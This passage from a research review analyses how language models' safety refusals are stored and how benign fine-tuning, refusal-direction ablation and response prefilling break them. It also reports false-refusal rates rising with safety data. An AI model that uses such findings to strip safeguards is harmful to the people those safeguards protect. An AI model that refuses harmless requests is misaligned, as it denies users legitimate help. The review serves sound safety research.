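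Concepts that the models learned more strongly also faded more. Part of this correlation comes from how learning and forgetting are measured. Learning is the score after the first stage minus the score before it, and forgetting is the score after the first stage minus the score after the second. Any random error in the score after the first stage therefore raises or lowers both.

*Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports a near-null result for token frequency. It tracked the neurons that respond to programming constructs, such as loops, as a model trained. For constructs that occurred ten times as often, the response stopped shrinking only about 1.2 times earlier. Token frequency added nothing after accounting for construct frequency. Frequency was also unrelated to the loss and to when the response settled in depth or sparsity.

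A study of one code model suggests that it organises its representations by function. The keyword "for" is one token at the start of an unindented line and another when indented, and the two have unrelated embeddings. The overlap between the sets of neurons that respond to them rose from 44 per cent of the possible maximum early in training to 59 per cent at the end. Counting each token separately would miss this shared role. The study covers ordinary training, so its result may not carry over to post-training.

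### The repetitiveness of safety data

Word statistics may be more informative about safety tuning, because refusals are repetitive. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) compared about 100,000 responses from each of three safety datasets with the same number from general instruction data. It measured the share of distinct 2-grams, which is the number of different pairs of neighbouring words divided by the total number of pairs. Twenty copies of a five-word refusal contain 80 pairs, only 4 of them different, and so score 0.05. It also measured entropy, which is lower when a few words make up most of the text.

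| Responses | Entropy | Distinct 2-grams |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, safety | 9.18 | 0.048 |
| WildGuardMix, safety | 11.11 | 0.152 |
| Tulu 3, safety part | 10.05 | 0.103 |
| Tulu 3, general part | 12.05 | 0.205 |

Liu and colleagues' main comparison, 0.048 against 0.205, uses the most repetitive of the three datasets. The average across all three is about 0.10, still only half the general figure.

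They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on mixtures with different shares of safety data. False refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request, rose from 63 per cent with no safety data to 84 per cent with 40 per cent safety data and 97 per cent with only safety data. The 63 per cent figure is surprisingly high for a model fine-tuned without safety examples, and the paper defines its measure as a precision rather than a simple rate, so the trend is more reliable than the individual figures.

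The internal representations changed as well. Liu and colleagues found the main directions along which activations vary and compared the third with its counterpart in the model trained without safety data. The cosine similarity fell to 0.85 at a 40 per cent share and 0.75 at 100 per cent. Adding a penalty that stopped activations from varying mostly along a few directions reduced false refusals by 35 percentage points, while the model still refused 98 per cent of unsafe requests.

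Liu and colleagues blame repetitive wording, but these experiments vary the amount of safety data, not its diversity. A larger share of refusals would probably make a model refuse more even if every refusal were worded differently. Separating the two effects would require runs with the same share of safety data but different numbers of refusal wordings, say 10 in one and 10,000 in another.

Contextual diversity is also ambiguous in safety data, where the harmful requests vary but the responses follow templates. If all 100,000 responses begin with "I'm sorry, but", then "sorry" occurs in every example and has the highest possible diversity by Adelman and colleagues' definition. Its diversity may be low by Hamilton and colleagues' definition, because the words right beside it are always the same. The two measures could therefore lead to opposite forecasts for the word most closely associated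 with refusal.

### The missing direct test

We found no study that tests whether a word's contextual diversity predicts how much its representation changes in post-training. The closest is *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026), which compared models whose post-training emphasised different parts of speech. In the final layer, CKA similarity to the base model was 0.810 when post-training emphasised verbs, 0.796 for nouns, 0.790 for adjectives and 0.743 for all parts of speech together. The source of the training text mattered about as much, with a similarity of 0.751 for scientific papers and about 0.79 to 0.80 for the other sources. Parts of speech differ in frequency, diversity and grammatical role, so these results can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

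A direct test would need a model with public pretraining data, such as OLMo, so that researchers could count how often each word appeared in pretraining and in how many contexts. They could choose several hundred words and build fine-tuning sets in which each word occurs either 100 or 1,000 times, in either 10 or 100 different contexts. Randomly assigning words to these four conditions would remove the usual correlation between frequency and diversity. The researchers would then compare each word's activations in the same held-out sentences before and after fine-tuning, at several layers and with more than one measure of change.

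The test would also need a control equivalent to the shuffled text that Dubossarsky and colleagues used. One option is to fine-tune the starting model on its own sampled responses. The expected gradient at the start is then zero, for the reason given in the theory section, so any early relation between frequency and movement would come from noise or the optimiser. The test would also have to compare how well movement is predicted by the counts and by the model's own probability for each word in context. Those probabilities take only one pass through the data to compute, and in Sun and colleagues' experiments they predicted differences that word frequency could not.

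## Where safety tuning is held in the network

Knowing which parts of the network a model's refusals depend on helps predict whether further training will damage those refusals. Researchers have looked for these parts among directions in activation space, positions in the response and directions in weight space. In each case, refusal seems to depend heavily on a small part of what they examined. They disagree about whether that part is used only for refusal, which affects whether a developer could protect it without blocking other learning.

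### One refusal direction or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights and extracted a refusal direction from each, as Du and colleagues later did to compare stages of training. Removing this direction from the activations made the models far less likely to refuse harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga.

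These experiments show that the direction controls refusal, but other directions may control it too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks the model cannot do. The directions differed, and those for safety and content policy resembled one another more than the rest. Yet steering a model along any of them had similar effects on how much it refused. Analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that this was because the kinds of refusal shared a core set of features, with additional features that shaped the style of the response.

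*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, describes two further complications. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the tokens just after it. The harmfulness signal could remain even when a manipulated prompt suppressed refusal. If harmfulness and refusal are represented separately, fine-tuning could damage one representation without damaging the other.

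### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their base models at each position in a harmful answer. The KL divergence between their predictions was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. They call this shallow safety alignment. A tuned model is unlikely to begin a harmful answer, but if one has already begun, the model often continues it much as the base model would.

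Changing only the opening of a response can make harmful responses much less frequent, because pretraining already teaches models how refusals continue. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful responses to 68.6 per cent of harmful requests, but to 2.1 per cent when its response began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4 and 1.0 per cent.

This also suggests why safety training changes little beyond the opening of a response. Suppose that a base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.01 and each later token 0.9. The errors that drive the gradient are then 0.99 at the first token and 0.1 at each later one. Qi and colleagues add that people rarely write training examples in which the model starts to comply and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the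 reward does little to change what would follow one.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* that the training signal weakens along the response because later tokens influence fewer subsequent predictions. To find where training is incomplete, they count "base-favoured tokens", tokens to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the tuned model does. Harmful contexts had about 45 such tokens at the first positions and 35 after position 15, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting or common words.

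The count is hard to interpret. Probabilities sum to 1, so whenever two models differ, each must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. The count was also highest at the start of the response, where safety tuning had changed the model most, so a high count can't simply mean that training is unfinished. The base model was Llama 3.1 while the tuned one was Llama 3, so the version change may explain some of the difference. Better evidence that the tokens matter comes from suppressing them during generation, which cut the rate of harmful continuations after an already harmful opening from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent, with little change on most general benchmarks.

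Later fine-tuning seems to act on the same few positions. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues, the success rate of attacks on the model rose from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent. With a penalty that mainly restrained changes to the first five response tokens, it rose only to 3.2 per cent, and the summaries scored almost as well (50.1, against 51.7 without the penalty). The penalty lowered performance more on school mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4 per cent instead of 41.7.

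Safety tuning can reach further into a response than this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured how strongly they suppressed unsafe text at each position. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 2.7 times that of standard DPO. Even when safety tuning has only a shallow effect on the output, the model may still represent harm internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signal of harmfulness became clearer further into a harmful response. The signal was easiest to read at an inserted marker that opens the assistant's turn, and much harder at the generated tokens.

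### Refusals after 100 harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed search of the weights in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They gave two released assistants, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, extra safety tuning on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, which lowered the attack success rate to zero. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless general instructions, using full fine-tuning, LoRA, or adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM). ASAM computes each gradient after nudging the weights in the direction that most raises the loss, which steers training towards flat regions, where small weight changes affect the loss less.

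The table shows attack success rates and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25 per cent.

| Starting model | Method | Attack success before / after 100 / after 5,000 examples (%) | MMLU before / after 100 / after 5,000 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | Full | 6.2 / 75.4 / 71.2 | 68.6 / 55.0 / 28.0 |
| Llama, as released | LoRA | 6.2 / 2.4 / 44.8 | 68.6 / 68.2 / 65.3 |
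| Llama, as released | ASAM | 6.2 / 63.3 / 68.5 | 68.6 / 59.6 / 35.9 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | Full | 0 / 59.6 / 67.6 | 63.1 / 47.2 / 27.6 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | LoRA | 0 / 11.0 / 31.2 | 63.1 / 65.3 / 63.2 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | ASAM | 0 / 42.1 / 49.4 | 63.1 / 53.2 / 35.8 |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | Full | 0 / 67.5 / 57.6 | 73.7 / 68.7 / 48.5 |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | LoRA | 0 / 2.5 / 16.7 | 73.7 / 73.8 / 70.5 |
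| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | ASAM | 0 / 24.5 / 34.2 | 73.7 / 72.6 / 62.8 |

A Llama model given DPO safety training did no better. Its attack success rate rose from 0 to 67.0 per cent after 100 examples and 67.9 per cent after 5,000.

Guo and colleagues describe this as asymmetric fragility, in which safety collapses and general ability declines only mildly. This fits Qwen after 100 examples, but not Llama. The released Llama model lost about 31 per cent of its margin over guessing on MMLU after 100 examples, and after 5,000 it was barely better than guessing. Full fine-tuning with these settings damaged the whole model, so the LoRA runs are better evidence for the asymmetry. In those runs, the released Llama model lost only 3 points on MMLU after 5,000 examples, while its attack success rate rose from 6.2 to 44.8 per cent.

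The collapse is also larger than in some similar experiments. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Llama assistant on three narrow harmless tasks and found attack success rates of 8 to 31 per cent. They used the same harmful requests but a different judge. The data and training settings also differed, so the gap has no single obvious cause.

One common explanation for such damage is gradient conflict. A few harmless examples may have gradients that oppose safety tuning, and training on those would do most of the harm. Guo and colleagues tested this by ranking harmless examples with two published measures of conflict. They report that low-conflict, high-conflict and random sets of 100 examples all broke safety to a comparable degree. This overstates the similarity. By the first measure, the low-conflict sets gave attack success rates of 53 to 55 per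 cent, against 63 to 83 per cent for random sets. By the second, the low-conflict sets did less damage than random ones in two of three comparisons. Conflict therefore affects how bad the damage is, but avoiding conflicting examples does not prevent it.

### The safety Fisher

Guo and colleagues explain the collapse with Fisher information. For each weight matrix in each layer of the Llama model, they computed an empirical Fisher matrix from 100 harmful requests answered with refusals (the safety Fisher) and another from 100 science questions answered correctly (the utility Fisher). They used the eigenvalues of these matrices instead of the diagonals. Each eigenvalue measures sensitivity to changing several weights together along one direction, so it accounts for changes that cancel out. The toy network's Fisher matrix for w and a, with 9 and 4 on the diagonal and 6 off it, has eigenvalues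 of 13 and 0, so all its sensitivity lies along one direction.

Before the extra safety tuning, the largest eigenvalue made up an average of 49.1% of the total of the top 64 for safety and 27.1% for utility across the network. In the next-to-last layer, the shares were 71.8% and 22.3%. The extra safety tuning lowered the largest safety eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the largest safety eigenvalue of the last layer's MLP output projection by a factor of 11.2, while the safety eigenvalues of the middle layers kept falling. In a model trained on the science questions, the equivalent rise was only a factor of 1.2.

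The higher concentration for safety could simply reflect how similar refusals are to each other. If 100 gradients have equal length and every pair has a cosine similarity of c, the largest eigenvalue holds a share of (1 + 99c)/100, or roughly c. A share of 0.49 is therefore expected from gradients with an average similarity of about 0.49. Refusals tend to repeat the same phrases, as word counts of safety data show, whereas answers to science questions vary. A fairer control would use a harmless task with equally repetitive answers.

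Zhang, He and colleagues report related evidence with the same weakness. In four models, the 20 leading directions of a safety gradient accounted for 86 to 95 per cent of its squared size. But for a single example, the rank of a weight matrix's gradient can't exceed the number of tokens processed, so a short example produces a low-rank gradient whatever its subject. Their comparison between examples is more informative. On a scale from 0 to 1, the leading directions for one general refusal overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94 with those for the whole safety set, so different refusals push the weights in similar directions.

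### How much of the low Fisher is confidence

The hundredfold fall after safety tuning may largely reflect the higher probability that the tuned model assigns to refusals. Guo and colleagues took their 100 harmful requests from the set they had used for safety tuning, and computed the Fisher with refusals as the answers. Training on answers raises their probability, which shrinks their gradients. In the yes-or-no model from the theory section, the empirical Fisher falls a hundredfold when the answer's probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99, even though the logit's sensitivity to the parameter is unchanged.

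By the same arithmetic, if harmless fine-tuning lowers the probability of a refusal token from 0.99 to about 0.967, the token's empirical Fisher rises by a factor of 11.2. The sharpening could therefore result from less confident refusals, and the smaller rise for science questions would follow from the smaller loss of accuracy on them (from 90.9 to 77.4 per cent).

A change in confidence alone should raise or lower the Fisher throughout the network, because the error at the output multiplies the gradients in every layer. But the measured Fisher rose near the output and fell in the middle, so something else about the last layers also changed, such as the size of the activations entering them or the way the model uses their output. Repeating the measurement on new harmful requests, and dividing each gradient by the size of the output error, would show how much of the pattern remains. It would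 also help to sample the answers from the model, as Guo and colleagues do in their theoretical definition but not in their experiments.

This result is also hard to use as a forecast, because Guo and colleagues measured the sharpening after fine-tuning on the 100 examples, when the model was already complying with most harmful requests. They suggest that safety is fragile because high curvature near the output lets small updates disturb refusals. But the safety Fisher was at its lowest just before fine-tuning, and reading that as stability would have led to the wrong prediction that refusals would hold.

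Low Fisher guarantees stability only for small changes, so a short training run can still undo a confident refusal that has low Fisher. In the yes-or-no model with p at 0.99, the Fisher is 0.0099, and the quadratic formula gives a KL of 0.18 if the logit falls by 6. The true KL is about 1.55, because the curve gets much steeper as p falls to 0.20.

### Whether the recognition of harm survives

Guo and colleagues conclude from three kinds of evidence that safety tuning works mainly as routing. Pretraining gives a model representations of harmful content, and safety tuning connects them to refusal. Harmless fine-tuning breaks this connection near the output but leaves the representations in place.

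The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the activations after each layer, as if that layer were the last. The refusal margin at each layer is the highest logit among refusal tokens minus the highest among compliance tokens, measured at the first token of the response. In the safety-tuned model, this margin became positive in the late layers. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the refusal logit still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logit rose earlier and further, so the margin never became positive.

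The rise in the refusal logit suggests that the model came to favour compliance without losing its tendency to refuse. However, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so the rise is little evidence of this unless other tokens' logits rose less. Measuring the refusal logit on harmless requests would provide a baseline. If it rose just as much there, the rise would not be evidence that the model still recognises harm.

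The second kind of evidence comes from activation patching. They copied the activation at the same position from the safety-tuned model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying it after the last layer restored 96.9 per cent of the refusal margin, and the reverse swap removed refusal from the safety-tuned model. Only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after the last layer. If fine-tuning had left those two unchanged, the copy would have restored exactly 100 per cent wherever in the network the damage had occurred. The results therefore do not support their conclusion that the final layer is the main cause.

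The weaker effects of patches at earlier layers are more informative. A safety-tuned activation at this position was not enough to produce refusal once the fine-tuned late layers had processed it. Fine-tuning may have changed those layers, or they may have attended to altered activations at other positions. Moving the last few layers' *weights* from one model to the other would separate these explanations.

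The third is how easily refusal returns. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0, and after fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 were enough. The repair mostly did not affect benchmark scores, but accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell by 11 points in one Llama model and 13 in one Qwen model. Zhang, He and colleagues needed only one safety example after deliberately harmful fine-tuning. It reduced Llama 3.1's attack success rate from 95.5 to 0 per cent and Qwen2.5's from 98.8 to 10.0 per cent, slightly below the 12.1 per cent measured before fine-tuning. The choice of example mattered. On Llama 2, general refusals left almost no harmful responses, while with refusals about particular kinds of harm, between 0.6 and 16.4 per cent of responses were still harmful.

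Such quick recovery suggests that training does not have to rebuild the recognition of harm from nothing. But that recognition may come from pretraining, so a model that never had safety tuning might learn to refuse almost as quickly. The experiments would need to include such a model for comparison to show that anything from the safety tuning survived.

Guo and colleagues also started the damaged models' responses with a fixed refusal phrase, which lowered the attack success rate from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in one model and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in another. They reason that the phrase adds no knowledge, so the safety representations must be intact. But Qi and colleagues saw the same effect in base models with no safety tuning, so it shows only that a model can continue a refusal once one has begun.

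Other studies support the broader conclusion. *DataShield* (2026) compared activations before and after harmless fine-tuning. Harmful and harmless prompts stayed clearly separate and the score for perceived harmfulness rose, but so did the score for compliance. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) builds a defence on the same distinction between recognising harm and acting on it. Separation between prompts is a weak test, though, because harmful and harmless requests also differ in subject and vocabulary. A model could separate them by those features without using the difference to decide whether to refuse. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the direction that separated the two groups in a base model had almost no effect on refusals in the finished assistant.

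Guard models, which classify requests as safe or unsafe for other systems, are a possible counterexample to the routing account. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 harmless instructions. In WildGuard, refusals fell from 35 to 5 per cent while the separation between harmful and harmless prompts rose slightly, which fits the account. In LlamaGuard, the separation fell by about a quarter. In Granite Guardian, refusals fell from 85 to 0 per cent and the separation disappeared.

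The Granite result looks more like general breakdown than a specific loss of harm recognition. The average activations for the two groups became identical, and the model neither refused nor gave a harmful answer in any response. The behavioural test used only 20 harmful prompts, so the 85 per cent refusal rate represents 17 refusals. Even so, the LlamaGuard result suggests that fine-tuning can weaken the internal distinction, so a defence that assumes this distinction always survives would be risky.

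### Why LoRA and flat training protect less as data grows

Guo and colleagues also apply the routing account to LoRA and ASAM. They argue that both methods prevent the early collapse by limiting sharpening near the output, but that many small changes eventually add up and overwhelm the connection to refusal. With LoRA, attack success in the three models in the table was at most 11 per cent after 100 examples and 17 to 45 per cent after 5,000. ASAM gave much less protection on Llama than on Qwen.

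A simpler explanation fits the LoRA results about as well. LoRA preserved MMLU scores along with refusals, so it probably changed the model less in general, and training on more data then changed the model further. The results don't show that either method protects a pathway specific to safety. They suggest that testing after a short fine-tuning run can badly underestimate the damage from a longer one, at least with LoRA.

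### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

If refusal depended on its own set of directions in weight space, a fine-tuning service could remove those directions from each customer's update and keep the rest. Several defences assume roughly this kind of separation. For example, *LSSF* (2026) extracts a low-rank safety component from the difference between a safe and an unsafe model, then adds it back to repair a fine-tuned model.

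Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of the released assistant, and took the directions with the largest singular values in the difference as the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the assistants on mathematics problems or harmful responses, and kept only the part of each update that lay in that subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, keeping only this part should preserve the harmful effect of training and remove most of the gain in mathematics.

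For both kinds of training, the candidate subspace contained about the same fraction of each update's squared size as random subspaces did, but the effects on behaviour differed. This table, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of the full effect of fine-tuning remained when a quarter of the directions were kept.

| Model | Mathematics gain: candidate / random (%) | Rise in harmfulness: candidate / random (%) |
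|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 35 / 17 | 39 / 20 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 43 / 21 | 46 / 19 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 27 / 18 | 35 / 4 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0 / 14 | 32 / 12 |
| Llama-2 7B | 40 / 30 | 36 / 10 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the candidate directions are powerful for learning in general and have no special link to safety. The results from the two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the other three, the candidate subspace kept 20 to 31 percentage points more of the rise in harmfulness than a random one did. It kept at most 10 points more of the mathematics gain, and in Qwen-2.5 7B it kept 14 points less. The mathematics gains are small and rounded, so these percentages are rough, but they are consistent with some specialisation for safety. The results are still evidence against a clean division between safety and useful learning, because in four of the five models the same directions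 also carried a substantial part of the useful learning.

In a second experiment, a fifth of the training data was harmful, and the researchers removed the candidate directions from the update. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematics accuracy, and it reduced accuracy more than removing random directions did. The two effects were no easier to separate in any single layer.

They also compared the leading directions of different updates. The mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most, but if there were a shared safety subspace, the harmful update should have overlapped most with the original alignment. This could be because both fine-tuning runs started from the same assistant. The shared starting point can't explain why, in models they had tuned for safety themselves, the mathematics update overlapped most with the safety tuning. But that safety tuning was weak, and on Llama-2 7B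 it lowered harmfulness only from 4.27 to 3.54 on a scale of 1 to 5, while the released assistant scored 1.74.

Finally, they compared the main directions of activations on mathematics problems and on two sets of harmful prompts. The directions for the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics. This comparison can detect only differences in the directions along which activations vary most. In the earlier example of activations (100, 1) and (100, −1), harmful and harmless requests have almost the same leading direction, but the second coordinate separates them perfectly.

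This comparison could therefore miss a refusal direction like the one Arditi and colleagues found. Ponkshe and colleagues agree that the findings are compatible. A direction can control refusal in one model without being a stable subspace that is used only for safety and survives fine-tuning.

The conflict with Guo and colleagues is also smaller than it looks, because the two groups measured different things. The eigenvalue shares show that sensitivity on refusals is concentrated in a few directions, but not whether those directions are distinct from the leading directions of the utility Fisher. The projection experiments test whether the largest *changes* made by alignment serve only safety. A subspace with a quarter of a matrix's 4,096 directions has 1,024, so a few that matter only to refusal could be among them and make little difference to the result. They could also lie outside the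 subspace, if alignment changed refusal through small movements in sensitive directions.

There is evidence that a more separate mechanism produces harmful responses. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that, after harmless fine-tuning, pruned models were less harmful than unpruned ones, by 88 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B but only 32 per cent in the largest Qwen model. The decision to refuse may not be separable, even if the ability to write harmful text is.

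A more direct test would compute the leading Fisher directions for refusals and for a customer's task in the same model, before any fine-tuning, and measure how much they overlap. If the argument in the theory section is right, damage should be greatest where both Fishers are high. The larger the overlap, the more that removing the safety directions from an update to protect refusals would also restrict the learning the customer wanted. Both Fishers should use answers sampled from the model as well as the fixed ones, so that weights are not judged insensitive just because the model refuses confidently.

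## Forecasting safety loss from harmless fine-tuning data

Harmless datasets differ greatly in how much they weaken a model's refusals. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on random samples of ordinary data. Before fine-tuning, the model complied with none of their harmful test requests. It complied with an average of 13 per cent after fine-tuning on 100 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and 41 per cent after fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems. A developer who could predict this difference could change the data, or at least test the model more thoroughly before release.

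### Why random updates should be harmless

If refusals depend on only a few directions in weight space, it is surprising that harmless data affects them at all. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this puzzle by considering a random update. On average, a subspace with d dimensions contains a fraction d/n of the squared length of a random vector in n dimensions. If a model has 3 billion weights and refusals depend on a subspace with 1,000 dimensions, the fraction is one in 3 million. A random update of length 1 would then move the model by only about 0.0006 within that subspace, so it should almost never affect refusals.

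Part of the puzzle comes from the unrealistic assumption that fine-tuning updates are random. Two random vectors in 7 billion dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.00001, positive or negative. When He and colleagues compared gradients on harmless examples with gradients on harmful answers, the average similarity was 0.05 for examples that ask for lists and −0.04 for random Alpaca examples. These values are small but thousands of times larger in magnitude than chance would typically produce. Gradients on harmful answers are only a stand-in for the sensitive subspace, but the results suggest that ordinary data often affects it from the first step.

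Springer and colleagues allow that the first gradient can overlap directly with the sensitive directions. Their main theory covers cases where it does not and training still harms refusals.

### How curvature can bend the path

The theory applies when a model and a fine-tuning task together meet three requirements, which Springer and colleagues call the Alignment Instability Condition:

1. The Fisher information for refusals is concentrated in a few directions with large eigenvalues.
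2. The first fine-tuning gradient is nearly at right angles to those directions.
3. As training moves the weights, the gradient turns towards those directions.

The third requirement, curvature coupling, is the new idea. Suppose a model has two weights, u and s, which both start at 0, and refusals depend only on s. The fine-tuning loss is −u − 0.2us. At the start, changing s doesn't affect the loss because u is 0, so the first gradient step changes only u. Once u has risen, raising s lowers the loss, so training begins to raise s too.

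With very small gradient steps, u grows in proportion to training time t, and s grows as 0.1t². If s has a Fisher information of 100, the quadratic KL formula gives the harm to refusals as ½ × 100 × s² = 0.5t⁴. The table compares this with the harm from a task that overlaps directly with the sensitive direction and moves s at a steady rate of 0.01.

| Training time | s, curved path | Harm, curved path | s, direct overlap | Harm, direct overlap |
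|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.0008 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.4 | 0.016 | 0.0128 | 0.004 | 0.0008 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16 on the curved path, but only by 4 with direct overlap.

The general derivation follows the same steps. Let g be the first gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. After a short time t, the weights have moved by about −tg, so the gradient has changed to about g − tHg. Adding up the movement gives

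change in weights ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

The first term has no component in the sensitive subspace, so only the second contributes there. Let γ be the length of the part of Hg inside the subspace, with each direction weighted by the square root of its Fisher eigenvalue. The harm is then

½ × (½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

In the example, Hg is 0.2 along s and the square root of the Fisher is 10, so γ is 2 and the harm is 0.5t⁴, as before.

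Removing the sensitive part of the first gradient might therefore not keep the rest of the run safe. An early safety test could also be falsely reassuring. If the law held for a whole run, the harm a tenth of the way through would be only a ten-thousandth of the final harm, compared with a hundredth under direct overlap.

### Limits of the fourth-power law

The law is a lower bound on the harm during an initial period of unspecified length. It assumes plain gradient steps instead of Adam. In its simplest form, it also assumes that the safety-tuned model gives every ideal response with exactly the ideal probability. An appendix replaces this last assumption with a weaker local condition.

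Even a little direct overlap delays the fourth-power pattern. If the example added a steady movement of 0.01 along s to the curved path, the steady movement would contribute more than the bend until t reached 0.1. The pattern can therefore appear only after the bend dominates and before the approximation breaks down.

The proof also has a gap, because it approximates the harm with an error that may grow as t³. For small t, this is much larger than t⁴ (a hundred times larger at t = 0.01), so the bound can fall below zero in the period it is supposed to cover. The gap may be partly repairable. KL is never negative, so there can be no cubic term if the first gradient has exactly zero Fisher information. But the harm then includes other fourth-power terms, which come from the curvature of the response probabilities and could cancel the effect of the coupling.

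The sensitive subspace also rotates as the weights change. Springer and colleagues show that this rotation subtracts a term that also grows as t² from the bound on movement. The result therefore holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable" under their condition, but they do not measure whether real fine-tuning tasks meet the third requirement. They describe the second-order calculation as computationally prohibitive. However, estimating Hg seems feasible. One could compute the gradient, take a tiny step along it, compute the gradient again and divide the difference by the step size.

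Their experiments also do not measure harm at successive training times, so they do not test the fourth-power curve. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, because it tracked models throughout benign fine-tuning. It defined a harmful direction in weight space as the change produced by training a copy of the model on unsafe responses. As Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 examples from Dolly, another general instruction dataset, its movement along this direction rose from 0 to 6, while its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1.

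This slow start and sudden collapse resemble the fourth-power law, but the mechanism looks different. In the theory, movement into the sensitive subspace accelerates, whereas Qwen3-8B moved fastest along the harmful direction at the start and had slowed by the time safety collapsed. This does not refute the theory, because the harmful direction may differ from the sensitive Fisher directions. Llama-3.1-8B lost safety more evenly when trained on Alpaca, so the sudden collapse is not universal.

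### The overlap score

The first of two experiments by Springer and colleagues tested whether the safety Fisher is concentrated in a few directions. They computed gradients on 100 safe responses, compressed the gradient for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers by random projection, and found that the Fisher eigenvalues fell steeply in every layer. This supports the first requirement only weakly, because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so most of the 4,096 had to be zero whatever the responses contained.

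The second experiment tested an overlap score, dᵀFd, where d is the change in weights caused by fine-tuning and F is the safety Fisher. The score is twice the quadratic estimate of KL. In the toy network, raising w by 0.02 and a by 0.03 gives a score of 0.0144, whereas raising w by 0.02 and lowering a by 0.03 gives 0, because their effects cancel.

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. Two of the datasets contained bad financial or medical advice and came from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025, in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. The table shows average harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5.

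| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, flagged as risky | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
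| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the overlap scores for the two bad-advice datasets were similar to those for harmful answers, while those for ordinary data were lower. Springer and colleagues plot the scores across layers but report no error rate or correlation. They also do not compare the overlap score with a simpler predictor, the size of the weight change. That comparison matters because the overlap score also rises with the size of d.

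The overlap score did worst on harmless data. The Alpaca examples that He and colleagues' gradient method flagged contained nothing harmful, but fine-tuning on them raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70. Their overlap scores did not clearly stand out from those of ordinary data. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random projection added noise, or that Alpaca's variety made the result less clear. Fine-tuning on school mathematics also made Qwen nearly as harmful as fine-tuning on bad advice did, although the score placed the mathematics among the safer datasets. The score did detect the bad advice, but a content filter might well recognise that too.

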